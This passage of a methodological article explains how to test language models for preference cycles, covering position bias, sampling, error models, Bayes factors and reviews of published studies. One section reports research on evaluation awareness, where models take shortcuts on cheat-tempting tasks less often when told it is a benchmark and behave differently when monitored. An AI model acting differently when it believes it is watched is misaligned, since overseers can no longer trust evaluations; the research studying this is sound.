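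A second version of the test puts all three pairs of a triple into one conversation. Only this version can show whether a model keeps one ranking throughout. Fillers between the three questions do help here, because without them the model could easily detect the pattern and correct its answers.

### How position bias hides a cycle

Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the researcher asks "x or y?", "y or z?" and "z or x?", the model answers x, y and z, which is a perfect cycle. If the last question is "x or z?" instead, the model gives the perfect ranking x, y, z. Both results reflect only the order of the options in each question.

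Asking every question in both orders removes this problem, but the model then picks x in half of all questions about x and y, and the same happens with the other pairs. A probability of one half is just enough to satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The three probabilities add up to 1.5, which satisfies the triangle inequality, so the model passes both tests without having any preference.

A strong position bias can hide a real cycle in the same way. The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's. Suppose a model favours x over y, y over z, and z over x, each by 1 unit of log-odds, and listing an option first adds 4 units to its log-odds. The table shows how often the model would make each choice in the cycle.

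| How the model answers | Chosen option listed first | Chosen option listed second | Average | Total for the three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the options alone | 73% | 73% | 73% | 2.19 |
| By the options, with a strong pull to the first | 99% | 5% | 52% | 1.56 |
| Always the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.50 |

The preferences in the first two rows are identical. The cycle is clear in the first row, where its total is too high for a mixture of orderings to produce, but in the second row it is hard to distinguish from coin flips.

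Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages fixes this. In the second row, the log-odds are 5 when the option is first and −3 when it is second, so their average is 1, the original preference. Buchanan and Foster used an equivalent correction. Averaging works if the bias toward the first position is equally strong in both orders of a pair, even if it differs from pair to pair.

The correction needs accurate probabilities, which a small sample of answers does not provide. A model that picks an option 99.3% of the time, as in the second row, has about an 87% chance of picking it in all 20 of 20 trials, which would give infinite log-odds. If only the model's answers are available, the researcher can apply a stricter rule that counts a pair as settled only if the same option wins in both orders. If the winner depends on position in many of the pairs, the result is neither a ranking nor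 a cycle, and the researcher should report it as uninformative.

The order in which options are presented can affect a model's choices. Tak and colleagues offered models a bet on either an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls or an urn with an unknown mix. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B seemed indifferent between the urns, but its choices largely followed the order in which the urns appeared. Wasson and colleagues likewise found that whether a model's moral choices were transitive could depend on presentation order.

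### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster's study is the fullest published example of most of these steps. Every portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation, the measure of its risk, between 10% and 55%. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the model's next word was its answer. The study tested twelve models, seven open-weight and five proprietary. None of them wrote out any reasoning before answering, and all are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

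To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster presented the three portfolios in each triad two at a time. They scored a triad only if the first two answers formed a chain, such as a over b and b over c. The score is the share of those triads in which the third answer agreed with the chain. The first two answers form a chain in every cycle but in only a third of rankings, so a model that chose at random would score about 50%.

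They also offered each portfolio against itself. A model without position bias would split its answers evenly, so the fourth column would be 50%. For pairs that a fitted utility function rated as equally good, the last column gives the share in which the model picked the same position in both orders.

| Model | Transitivity score | Lowest score in three wordings | Share for the favoured position, identical portfolios | Equally good pairs settled by position |
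|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 98% | 97% | over 99% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96% | 90% | 99% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 97% | over 99% | 36% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99% | 89% | 96% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 89% | 60% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 98% | 58% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 96% | 87% | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | – | 96% | – |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 100% | – | over 99% | – |
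| GPT-4o | 100% | – | over 99% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | – | over 99% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 99% | – | over 99% | – |

Eleven of the twelve models had near-perfect transitivity. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which the paper's summary of the range leaves out. Some of Haiku's cycles may be noise because it was scored on 25 answers per question, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the two GPT-4o models scored 100% with the same number.

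The scores describe preferences after the correction for position. The raw answers were less orderly, especially when the options were close. Position determined the answer in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, but in 14% of ordinary trade-offs and 42% of equally good pairs. A model can therefore pass every dominance check and still answer close questions by position. Neighbouring options in a critical triple differ by small, opposing steps, so choices between them are likely to be close. Pairs of identical options are a better check for this bias than dominance checks.

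Buchanan and Foster do not report how far apart the portfolios in a triad were, so it is unclear whether any of these triads could have produced a threshold cycle. Their grid of 170 portfolios does contain suitable triads. For example, a model might choose the higher return when two portfolios' returns differ by more than 3 percentage points, and the lower risk otherwise. It would cycle on three portfolios with returns of 8%, 10% and 12% and respective standard deviations of 20%, 25% and 30%.

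This model would cycle on only 8,880 of the 804,440 triads that the grid allows, or 1.1%. Each open-weight model answered questions about 180 triads, so a random selection would have included about two on which this model would cycle. The actual selection was not random. In a third of the pairs, one portfolio was better on both counts, and such a pair cannot be part of a threshold cycle. The other pairs were trade-offs or equally good portfolios, which could be part of one with the right spacing. The high scores are good evidence that these models rarely cycle on ordinary portfolios, but they don't show how a model would choose on a triad built around its threshold.

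Buchanan and Foster also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function that they had chosen, which almost eliminated the position bias. One trained version followed its assigned function closely but still cycled on 5 of its 120 scored triads. Even a model with a single known utility function can thus produce a few cycles, most likely among options of nearly equal value. A researcher could also train one copy of a model to follow a single utility function and another to follow a threshold rule, then check that the protocol can distinguish them.

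### Reading the first token or repeating the question

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. When the answer is a single letter, these scores determine the choice probability. If u_A and u_B are the scores for the two letters, and the model gives one of them,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ)),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the model's answers more or less variable. With an open-weight model, the researcher can read the scores and get the exact probability from one run. Repeating the same prompt would add nothing.

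This method misses anything the model writes after the first token. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two answers. A model may begin with a formatting mark, a refusal or the start of an explanation, and the choice it then makes might differ from the answer with the higher first-token score. The researcher should add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same letter, as Buchanan and Foster did, and report how much probability falls outside the answers. Comparing the scores with some full answers written by the model also helps.

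Repeated sampling works with any model and records complete answers, including refusals. Buchanan and Foster used it for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, whose interfaces gave no token probabilities, and asked each question 20 to 50 times. But its estimates are imprecise. If a model chooses x 60% of the time, a majority of 25 answers will favor the other option about 15% of the time.

With both methods, temperature changes the total in the triangle inequality. It never changes which answer is more likely, so it cannot turn a majority ranking into a majority cycle. Suppose a model makes each of the three choices in a cycle two thirds of the time at a temperature of 1. The total is exactly 2, which a mixture of orderings can produce. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give 80% for each choice and a total of 2.4, which seems to rule out the mixture. At a temperature of zero, the model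 always gives the likelier answer, and the total is 3. Buchanan and Foster kept the temperature at 1, and a test for cycles should do the same.

### Answers with and without written reasoning

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this may remove the cycle that the test is meant to detect. A model that multiplies each chance by its prize will value gambles x, y and z in the critical triple at $1.50, $1.67 and $1.76. Because each gamble then has a single score, the model will rank them z, y, x.

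Tak and colleagues compared models with and without written reasoning on completeness, transitivity and two other axioms of rational choice. The models that reasoned in writing complied with the axioms more often overall, and they tended to maximise expected value even without being told to. In one task, a model chose between a sure amount and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 moved sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal. Models that answered directly often responded only weakly to expected value.

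Position bias persisted when Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average advantage of the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 units of log-odds. The advantage also rose in Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, while Qwen 3 8B went from favouring the first position by 0.31 to favouring the second by 1.14. The weight given to expected return also rose in all four models, but by a smaller factor than the position bias. Researchers who turn reasoning on therefore still need to present the options in both orders.

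A model asked for a one-letter answer may still calculate before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test of mathematics without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model with that ability can multiply 37% by $4.50 without writing anything down.

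The compressed control helps identify silent calculation. The expected values of its gambles are nearly equal, but y has the highest and x the lowest, so a model that calculates them exactly will rank the gambles y, z, x. The threshold rule and the linear trade-off in the earlier table both predict x, y, z.

The researcher should run the whole test both with and without written reasoning, estimate a threshold for each mode and report the results separately. A cycle that appears only without written reasoning would be evidence about the model's quick answers, but perhaps not about its choices after written reasoning. The researcher should keep the written reasoning because it may describe the rule the model followed, although it can be misleading. In one example from Tak and colleagues, a model offered $20 or $30 writes that it should answer "Indifferent" because it cannot receive money, and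 then picks the $30.

### Recognising the gambles and recognising a test

Tversky's gambles have appeared in the research literature for more than fifty years, so a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of them. The model might reproduce the preference cycle because those descriptions report what people chose, or avoid it because they call the cycle a mistake. The worked triple has the same problem, because its prizes are those of Tversky's gambles A, C and E and its chances of winning are within 2 percentage points of his.

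New numbers make the model less likely to recognize the question. For example, the researcher could offer a 33% chance of $8.60, a 40% chance of $7.80 and a 47% chance of $7.00, after calibrating with prizes of a similar size. A new cover story makes recognition even less likely. The model might choose between three repair firms, one with a 33% chance of finishing today and an $86 discount, one with a 40% chance and a $78 discount, and one with a 47% chance and a $70 discount. The customer gets the discount whether or not the firm finishes today, so multiplying the two numbers makes no sense, and the model has no ready-made formula for combining them into a single score. This version needs its own calibration. The researcher can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, where it thinks the question comes from, and should change the question if the model mentions Tversky.

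None of this prevents a model from detecting that it is being tested. A forced choice between two short options looks like a test whatever the numbers are. In Tak and colleagues' example with $20 and $30, the model's output mentions several times that the user might be testing it.

Recent models seem to notice tests more often and to act on that awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how this belief changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring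 them.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such effect directly. The prompt for a task that tempted models to cheat began with an extra line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. This reduced the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and its author calls the results tentative. It also concerned cheating, where a model that suspects a test has an obvious reason to behave better. A choice between two small gambles has no obviously good answer, though a model might still try to look rational by calculating expected values.

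The same method would work in a test for cycles. The researcher adds a line about a test to half of the prompts and compares the switch points and cycles in the two halves. A difference would show that the model's choices depend on whether it thinks someone is testing it. If there is no difference, either the belief doesn't matter or the model already assumed that every prompt was a test. A cover story that resembles the model's normal work, such as choosing which draft reply to send, makes the second explanation less likely.

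## How is a predicted cycle told apart from chance?

A model's answers to one triple can be summarized by three choice probabilities: x over y, y over z, and z over x. Even a model with a single ranking will sometimes produce the predicted cycle by mistake, so the researcher must decide how many cycles are too many to be due to chance. The main measure below is a proposal, while the error model and the Bayes factors come from published work, mostly on people.

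### The critical-minus-control contrast

The main measure is the rate of cycles in the predicted direction on critical triples minus the rate on their controls. If every question starts a new conversation, the answers are independent, and the rate for one triple is

P(x over y) × P(y over z) × P(z over x).

The table gives this rate for the worked triple and its three controls. Both choosers give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the linear chooser values a percentage point of chance at 10 cents.

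| Triple | Threshold rule | Linear trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9% |
| Compressed | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Stretched | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Moved middle | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Average of the controls | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Critical minus controls | 67.2 points | −4.8 points |

The threshold chooser's contrast against the compressed control alone is 0.729 − 0.081, or 64.8 percentage points. A consistent chooser has a contrast of zero if its ranking and error rate are the same on both triples.

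The linear chooser has a nonzero contrast because its ranking changes between triples. One error turns the ranking x, y, z into the predicted cycle, but the ranking z, y, x requires two. With an error rate of e, these rankings produce the predicted cycle at rates of e(1 − e)² and e²(1 − e), respectively, which never differ by more than 9.6 points. A change of ranking can therefore produce a small contrast, but not one near 67 points.

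The researcher should analyze each wording and number format separately, correct for position, and only then average the rates. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which averaging too early creates a cycle. In one set of answers, a model chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 60% and x over z 90%, so its ranking is x, y, z. In another, the figures are 20%, 90% and 0%, so its ranking is y, z, x. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a majority cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) that neither set contains.

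### Two ways to mistake errors for a cycle

The opposite cycle is a convenient control because it comes from the same answers, but it is unreliable because a chooser with an ordinary ranking can produce one cycle more often than the other. Suppose a model takes x over y 60% of the time, y over z 60% and x over z 55%. Its majority choices give the ranking x, y, z. It produces the predicted cycle with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.45, or 16.2%, and the opposite cycle with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.55, or 8.8%. In 1,000 passes, that would be about 162 predicted cycles and 88 opposite ones, a highly significant difference.

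The imbalance can be much larger when errors are equally likely on every pair. On the compressed control, both choosers cycle 8.1% of the time in one direction and 0.9% in the other. Such a surplus is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but a chooser with a consistent ranking and occasional errors could still produce it.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez describe a dispute among researchers testing regret theory, in which people choose by comparing what each gamble would have paid. Several studies found more cycles in the predicted direction than in the opposite direction. Critics replied that a transitive model with random errors could produce the same imbalance.

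When there are few answers, the predicted cycle can still appear by chance in a model's majority choices. With 25 answers per pair, the model in the example above has about a 22% chance of showing it. More answers reduce that risk, but an indifferent model has a one-in-eight chance of showing the cycle however many answers it gives.

The contrast can also be misleading, because critical triples may be harder than their controls. Suppose a model ranks every triple x, y, z but errs in 10% of its answers on the controls and 30% on the critical triple. Its rate of predicted cycles is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%, on the controls and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 14.7%, on the critical triple. The contrast is 6.6 points, even though the model has no cyclic preference.

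There are limits to how many predicted cycles each rival explanation can produce.

| How the model chooses | Highest possible rate of predicted cycles |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with the same error rate on all three pairs | 14.8% |
| A mixture of rankings, with a new draw for each answer | 29.6% |
| One ranking, with error rates that differ but stay below half | just under 50% |

The first limit is 4/27, which occurs when a third of the answers are wrong. The second limit, which Birnbaum derived, is 8/27. The third limit applies to a model that makes no errors on two pairs and errs almost half the time on the other.

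The first two explanations cannot produce a contrast above 30 points, because a control's rate cannot be below zero. The third can, but it never produces a majority for all three choices in the cycle. A researcher can therefore require both a contrast above 30 points and a majority for each of the three choices on the critical triple. A threshold chooser can produce a contrast above 30 points if it errs in no more than about a quarter of its answers.

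### Estimating errors from repeated questions

If a person answers the same question twice and gives different answers, at least one answer does not match a fixed preference. The true-and-error model uses these reversals to separate errors from real preferences. It assumes that a person has a true preference that lasts for a whole block of questions, and that errors are independent. Let p be the probability that the person truly prefers x to y in a given block, and e the error rate for that pair, which must be below one half. If the question appears twice in the block,

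P(x both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(one answer each way) = 2e(1 − e).

The second equation does not contain p, because people who prefer x and people who prefer y are equally likely to switch. Reversals therefore give the error rate without any assumption about transitivity. If the two answers differ in 32% of pairs, e is 0.2. If both answers are x in another 34%, p is 0.5.

For a triple, the true pattern can be either cycle or any of the six rankings, and errors can turn it into any other pattern. The probability of observing the predicted cycle is

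p_cycle(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) + p_xyz(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + … + p_opposite e₁e₂e₃,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the error rates for the three pairs, and the omitted terms cover the other five rankings. The transitive version of the model sets p_cycle and p_opposite to zero. If that makes the fit clearly worse, some of the cycles are real.

This analysis can reveal true cycles even when a mixture of rankings could also explain the separate choice percentages. In a made-up example in Birnbaum's 2011 paper, a person answers the three questions in each of 200 blocks. The person takes x over y 79.5% of the time, y over z 60% and z over x 59.5%. As proportions, these add up to 1.99, just under the limit of 2 for a mixture. But 71 of the 200 blocks contain the predicted cycle, whereas independent answers with those percentages would produce about 57. A model in which the person has a true cycle in 66%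 of blocks and the ranking x, z, y in the other 34% fits the data almost perfectly, while the best model without true cycles fits badly.

The method needs a lot of data. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, asked each person every question twice in each of 30 sessions. Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, found through simulation that the usual chi-square test is too conservative, so it misses real cycles. The test also uses the second set of answers in a block only to check whether it matches the first. In one group of simulations with 12 blocks per person, using all the answers cut the average squared error of the estimates by about a quarter, and a Bayesian method cut it by about half.

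The statistical model's assumptions are a problem when a language model answers each question in a new conversation. Each answer is then a separate draw from the same probability, so no true preference carries over from one answer to the next. A language model that picks x 60% of the time gives two different answers in 48% of repeated pairs. Under the formula, this implies a fixed preference for x with a 40% error rate, but the language model could equally well be switching between rankings.

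The mistake can make a mixture of rankings look like a cycle. If the AI model draws a new ranking for each answer, the earlier mixture of three equally common rankings produces each choice in the predicted cycle two thirds of the time. The true-and-error model fits these answers perfectly with a true cycle and a one-third error rate, although every answer came from a ranking. For separate conversations, the researcher should rely on the choice probabilities and the limits in the earlier table.

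The true-and-error model is more useful when each block is a single conversation that asks about all three pairs twice, with filler questions in between. However, the language model may copy its first answer when a pair is repeated. Its errors would then no longer be independent, the estimated error rate would fall towards zero, and the analysis would count almost every cycle as real. Comparing the reversal rate with the rate from separate conversations gives some idea of how often this happens.

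Reversing the order of the options for the second question introduces position bias. Birnbaum and Gutierrez did this with people, and on one pair of gambles 61 switched in one direction and 32 in the other, although the error model predicts equal numbers. A language model that always picks the first option would switch every time. Under the error model, the reversal rate is 2e(1 − e), which cannot exceed one half, so a rate clearly above 50% shows that the error model does not apply.

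### Bayes factors for rankings and cycles

Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the same data, are easy to calculate when one model is a restricted version of the other, as *Bayes factor testing of equality and order constraints on measures of association* (2018) shows. For a triple, the unrestricted model could treat every combination of the three choice probabilities as equally plausible in advance. The Bayes factor for a restriction is then

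share of combinations that satisfy it after the data ÷ share that satisfied it before.

Before any data are collected, 75% of the possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because six of the eight majority patterns are rankings. The predicted cycle accounts for 12.5% of the combinations, and a mixture of rankings can produce two thirds of them. Each Bayes factor is the share after the data divided by the share before. Since the share after the data cannot exceed 100%, the highest possible Bayes factors are 1.33 for weak stochastic transitivity, 1.5 for the mixture and 8 for the predicted cycle.

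*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* tested Llama models with Bayes factors of this kind. The study counted a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for a restriction and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. By that standard, one triple cannot provide substantial evidence for a ranking over the unrestricted model, no matter how many orderly answers it yields. The study's five-gamble sets can, because only 12% of combinations satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5% satisfy the mixture, so the highest possible values are about 8 and 20, respectively.

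The next table gives Bayes factors against the unrestricted model for one triple with 20 answers per pair. The first column shows how many of those 20 answers match the predicted cycle, with the same number for all three pairs.

| Answers for each choice | Predicted cycle | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 14 of 20 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
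| 18 of 20 | 8.0 | 0.0004 | below 0.001 |

With 12 of 20, the predicted cycle passes the 3.16 threshold, but the evidence against weak stochastic transitivity is inconclusive. With 14 of 20, there is substantial evidence against a single ranking but not against a mixture. Only the last row gives strong evidence against both a single ranking and a mixture. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018) explains this gradual change by noting that a Bayes factor is smaller when the data only just satisfy a restriction than when they satisfy it easily.

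A Bayes factor can also compare two exact predictions. Across the 11 pairs in the worked triple and its controls, the threshold rule and the linear chooser disagree only on x versus y and y versus z, both in the critical triple, so the other nine pairs cancel out. If the model makes the threshold rule's choice in 14 of 20 answers on each disputed pair, the Bayes factor for the threshold rule is about 600. The comparison does not test smooth rules or rounding, which can predict the same 11 choices.

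### More answers are not more triples

A very large Bayes factor for one triple supports a claim about that triple only. If a model cycles on the gambles in the worked example over 10,000 repetitions, the researcher knows its choice probabilities on those gambles very precisely but still has only one example of a predicted cycle. The cause could be peculiar to a 37% chance or a $4.50 prize.

The unit of replication is a matched set, made up of a critical triple and its three controls. The four triples do not count as separate replications, because they share prizes and gambles. Rewording the same gambles does not create a new set, though it shows whether a result depends on the wording. A new set needs different prizes and chances, and preferably a different cover story.

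Suppose the true contrast varies between sets with a standard deviation of 30 points, and sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to each set. With 20 sets, the average contrast has a standard error of 7.1 points. Collecting four times as many answers per set would reduce this only to 6.8 points, while using four times as many sets would reduce it to 3.5. Using exact probabilities from the model's token scores would still leave a standard error of 6.7 points, because this removes only the sampling noise.

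Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) followed this principle in a much larger study, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They tested Jev, a hosted model that sorts texts into categories and returns a probability for each option, to see whether adding a third option changes the odds between the first two. They made 299,463 calls to the model but used the 2,500 texts as their units of analysis, averaging repeated calls and different option orders within each text. To calculate confidence intervals, they resampled whole texts 10,000 times. A test for cycles can resample whole sets in the same way.

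### A plan fixed in advance

A researcher who has already seen the results can find a threshold, wording or group of triples that makes the cycles look as predicted. Rajput and colleagues guarded against this kind of selection by pre-registering their study, which means recording the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They wrote a decision rule for each of five hypotheses and froze the texts, added options and analysis code before the first measurement. They also ran a pilot on 200 texts and left it out of the final tests. Their study does not concern cycles, but most of its procedure can be used to test for them.

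A plan for testing one language model could look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Materials | 24 matched sets, spaced by a threshold estimated from other gambles |
| Main prediction | The 95% interval for the average contrast lies wholly above 30 points |
| Second prediction | All three predicted choices have majorities in at least 18 of the 24 critical triples |
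| Amount of data | 20 answers to each of the 132 prompts in a set, or 63,360 in all |
| Stopping rule | Stop at that number, with no analysis of the results before then |
| Excluding the model | Make no claim about cycles if it takes a dominated option more than 5% of the time |
| Unclear sets | Keep them, with a contrast of zero, if position decides any pair in the critical triple |
| Model version | Use one version throughout and stop if it changes |

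Under this plan, the main prediction could succeed despite some mistakes in the spacing. Suppose the model follows the threshold rule on three quarters of the sets and the linear trade-off on the rest, with 10% errors throughout. Its average contrast would be about 49 points, with an interval starting near 37, so the prediction would succeed. If it followed the threshold rule on only half the sets, the average would be about 31 points and the prediction would fail.

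Unclear sets stay in the analysis because dropping them could leave mainly the sets that support the hypothesis. If the researcher does exclude anything, the report should give the result with and without the exclusions. Rajput and colleagues excluded some paraphrased options under a rule fixed in advance, then showed that restoring them barely changed the estimate.

The stopping rule prevents false positives caused by repeated testing. A researcher who tests the results at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first success, will get a false positive about 14% of the time when there is no real effect. Testing many models also makes a false positive more likely. Rajput and colleagues used Holm's correction for their main group of ten tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer,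 and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

The plan must also specify how to correct for position when all 20 answers to a prompt agree, since the log-odds would be infinite. The Jev study had a similar problem with probabilities of exactly zero. It added 0.005 to both probabilities before taking the log-odds, and repeating the analysis with 0.01 gave the same verdicts.

A hosted model can change during a test or give slightly different probabilities for identical prompts. Jev's probabilities did vary this way, so Rajput and colleagues ran every option set twice to measure the noise. They also repeated 15,000 calls at the end and found no drift. Their account ran out of credit after 210,505 calls, which stopped the run for about six hours. Because they had shuffled all the calls together, the pause did not affect one experimental condition more than another, and they reported it as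 a deviation.

The whole study cost $6.79, so a researcher could easily run a test in private, see the result and register the plan afterwards. Rajput and colleagues offer their plan and raw data only on request, which makes the timing harder for readers to check. Researchers testing for cycles could address this by publishing a dated plan with the rules for generating the gambles, then having someone outside the team draw the final 24 sets at random.

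## What have tests on language models found?

No published study of a language model has followed a plan like this one. Most existing studies checked whether a model's choices were transitive, without predicting where cycles would occur. They found few clear majority cycles. They also found that a model's preferences often change with the order of the options or the kind of question.

### Ten Llama models on Tversky's gambles

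*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom*, by Kiwon Song, James Jennings and Clintin Davis-Stober, came closest to repeating Tversky's experiment. It tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024 and which are far behind current models. Five were base models, trained only to continue a text, and five were chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to answer users.

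The researchers used Tversky's Sets I, II and III and two sets from a 2014 study of people. The 2014 sets have the same chances of winning as Set I but larger prizes. In one, the expected value rises from gamble A to gamble E, as in Set I. In the other, the prizes fall so steeply that almost the same five expected values appear in reverse order.

Each set of five gambles gives ten pairs, or 20 questions when every pair appears in both orders. The chance was written as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, a number with a dollar sign or a number followed by "dollars", which gave six formats. Ten models answered the questions for five sets in all six formats with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. Each model completed the phrase "I choose Gamble" with a single token.

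For every combination of model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues calculated one Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity and one for a mixture of orderings. Only 11 of the 600 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. "Substantial" here means odds of a little over three to one, so some of the 11 may be due to chance.

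A model can exceed the mixture's limit while its majority choices still follow a ranking, so evidence against the mixture is not evidence of a cycle. The one violation of weak stochastic transitivity is the only evidence of a majority cycle. The paper does not report that cycle's direction, so we cannot tell whether a threshold rule would have predicted it. The study also had no control triples matched to critical ones.

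The lack of cycles is still informative because four of the five sets have the same small steps in the chance of winning as Tversky's original gambles. A model that ignored differences in chance up to some threshold between about 4 and 17 percentage points would have a preference cycle in each of these sets. Such a model would clearly fail both tests if it made few errors, but only one of the 300 combinations did. The main reservation is that the study pooled the two presentation orders, so a strong position bias could have hidden some cycles.

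Six of the 11 violations occurred when the question gave the chance as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign. None occurred when the question gave the chance as a fraction and kept the same prizes and dollar sign. Since most of the violations came from one model, they may reflect how that model processes certain numbers more than what it prefers.

Song and colleagues also compared the mixture with weak stochastic transitivity and found that the mixture usually fitted better, especially for the base models. The comparison partly measures how decisive a model is, so this result doesn't show that the base models switched between rankings. A model that always picks the first gamble chooses each gamble in a pair in exactly 10 of its 20 answers. Its Bayes factor is then close to the maximum of about 20 for the mixture and exactly 1 for weak stochastic transitivity. A model that answers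 at random gives similar results. A model that always follows one ranking gets the maximum of about 8 for weak stochastic transitivity but a lower value for the mixture, because its answers lie at the edge of what a mixture allows.

Decisiveness could also explain why only chat and instruct models broke the limit for mixtures. A model breaks that limit only if it makes the three choices in a cycle more than two thirds of the time on average, which an undecided model rarely does. The researchers instead suggest that the extra training made the models' answers more variable, and the published counts are consistent with both explanations.

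The paper's list of gambles appears to contain at least one mistake. In Tversky's Set II, the chances of winning were 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 out of 24. The paper gives 10/24 and 11/24 for the last two gambles, D and E, which are their chances in Set I. As printed, C has a higher chance of winning and a bigger prize than either D or E, and B has the same chance as D but a bigger prize. Seven of the ten triples would then contain a dominated pair, which cannot be part of a threshold cycle. The results are unaffected if the error is only in the printed list, but if the models were given these gambles, three of the 11 violations came from a set that Tversky never used. The printed list of random seeds also repeats one number, which would make two of every 20 answers copies of others.

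### Moral choices that change with the order of the options

Wasson and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the Llama study, tested five more recent models: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models chose which of two situations was morally worse, without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers read the probabilities from the first token. Each choice set had one situation for each of seven moral principles, which makes 21 pairs. With six severity bands and two presentation orders, each model had 12 choice sets, for a total of 60.

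The majority choices followed a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. This test is strict, because one cycle among the 35 triples in a set is enough to fail it. The 21 choices in a set can form about 2.1 million patterns, and only 5,040 of these are rankings, so a model choosing at random would pass about once in 400 sets.

The rankings were often weak, however. The model made every choice with a probability of at least 90% in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek followed a ranking in nine of its 12 sets but never reached 90% on every choice. A mixture of orderings could account for 13 of the 60 sets, five each from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek and three from Grok.

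Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the set of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In eight of the 30, it changed whether there was a ranking at all. One of Grok's rankings almost reversed. In the first order, Grok judged a driver who deliberately ran over a squirrel to be the worst of seven people. In the other order, it judged the driver second-least bad and ranked a man who cancelled a blind date as soon as he saw the woman as the worst.

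Both of Grok's answers in this example passed the test for a single ranking. Position bias alone can produce such a result if the pairs in a set follow one fixed list. A model that always chose the first situation would then give a ranking that reverses with the presentation order. A model with no moral preference can therefore produce a perfect ranking in a transitivity test that uses only one presentation order.

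When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the tests for both a single ranking and a mixture. In all four, physical harm ranked worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Gemini's averages were compatible with a mixture even though none of its 12 sets was. This can happen because answers that no mixture can produce may still have an average within the limits for a mixture. The reverse cannot happen, since an average of mixtures is always another mixture.

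The researchers call the shared ranking an artefact of averaging. That may be too strong. Averaging over the two presentation orders is a standard way to remove position bias, so some of the agreement could be a real preference that the bias had hidden. Averaging over the six bands is harder to defend, because each band describes different situations. The shared ranking may also reflect the situations chosen, because in every band people had rated the example of physical harm as more severe than the example of disloyalty.

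The exception was Llama 4, whose averages cycled on 11 of the 35 triples, compared with about nine expected from coin flips. The researchers did not predict which triples would cycle, so these results also do not show whether a threshold rule was involved.

### How one ranking and several can both fit

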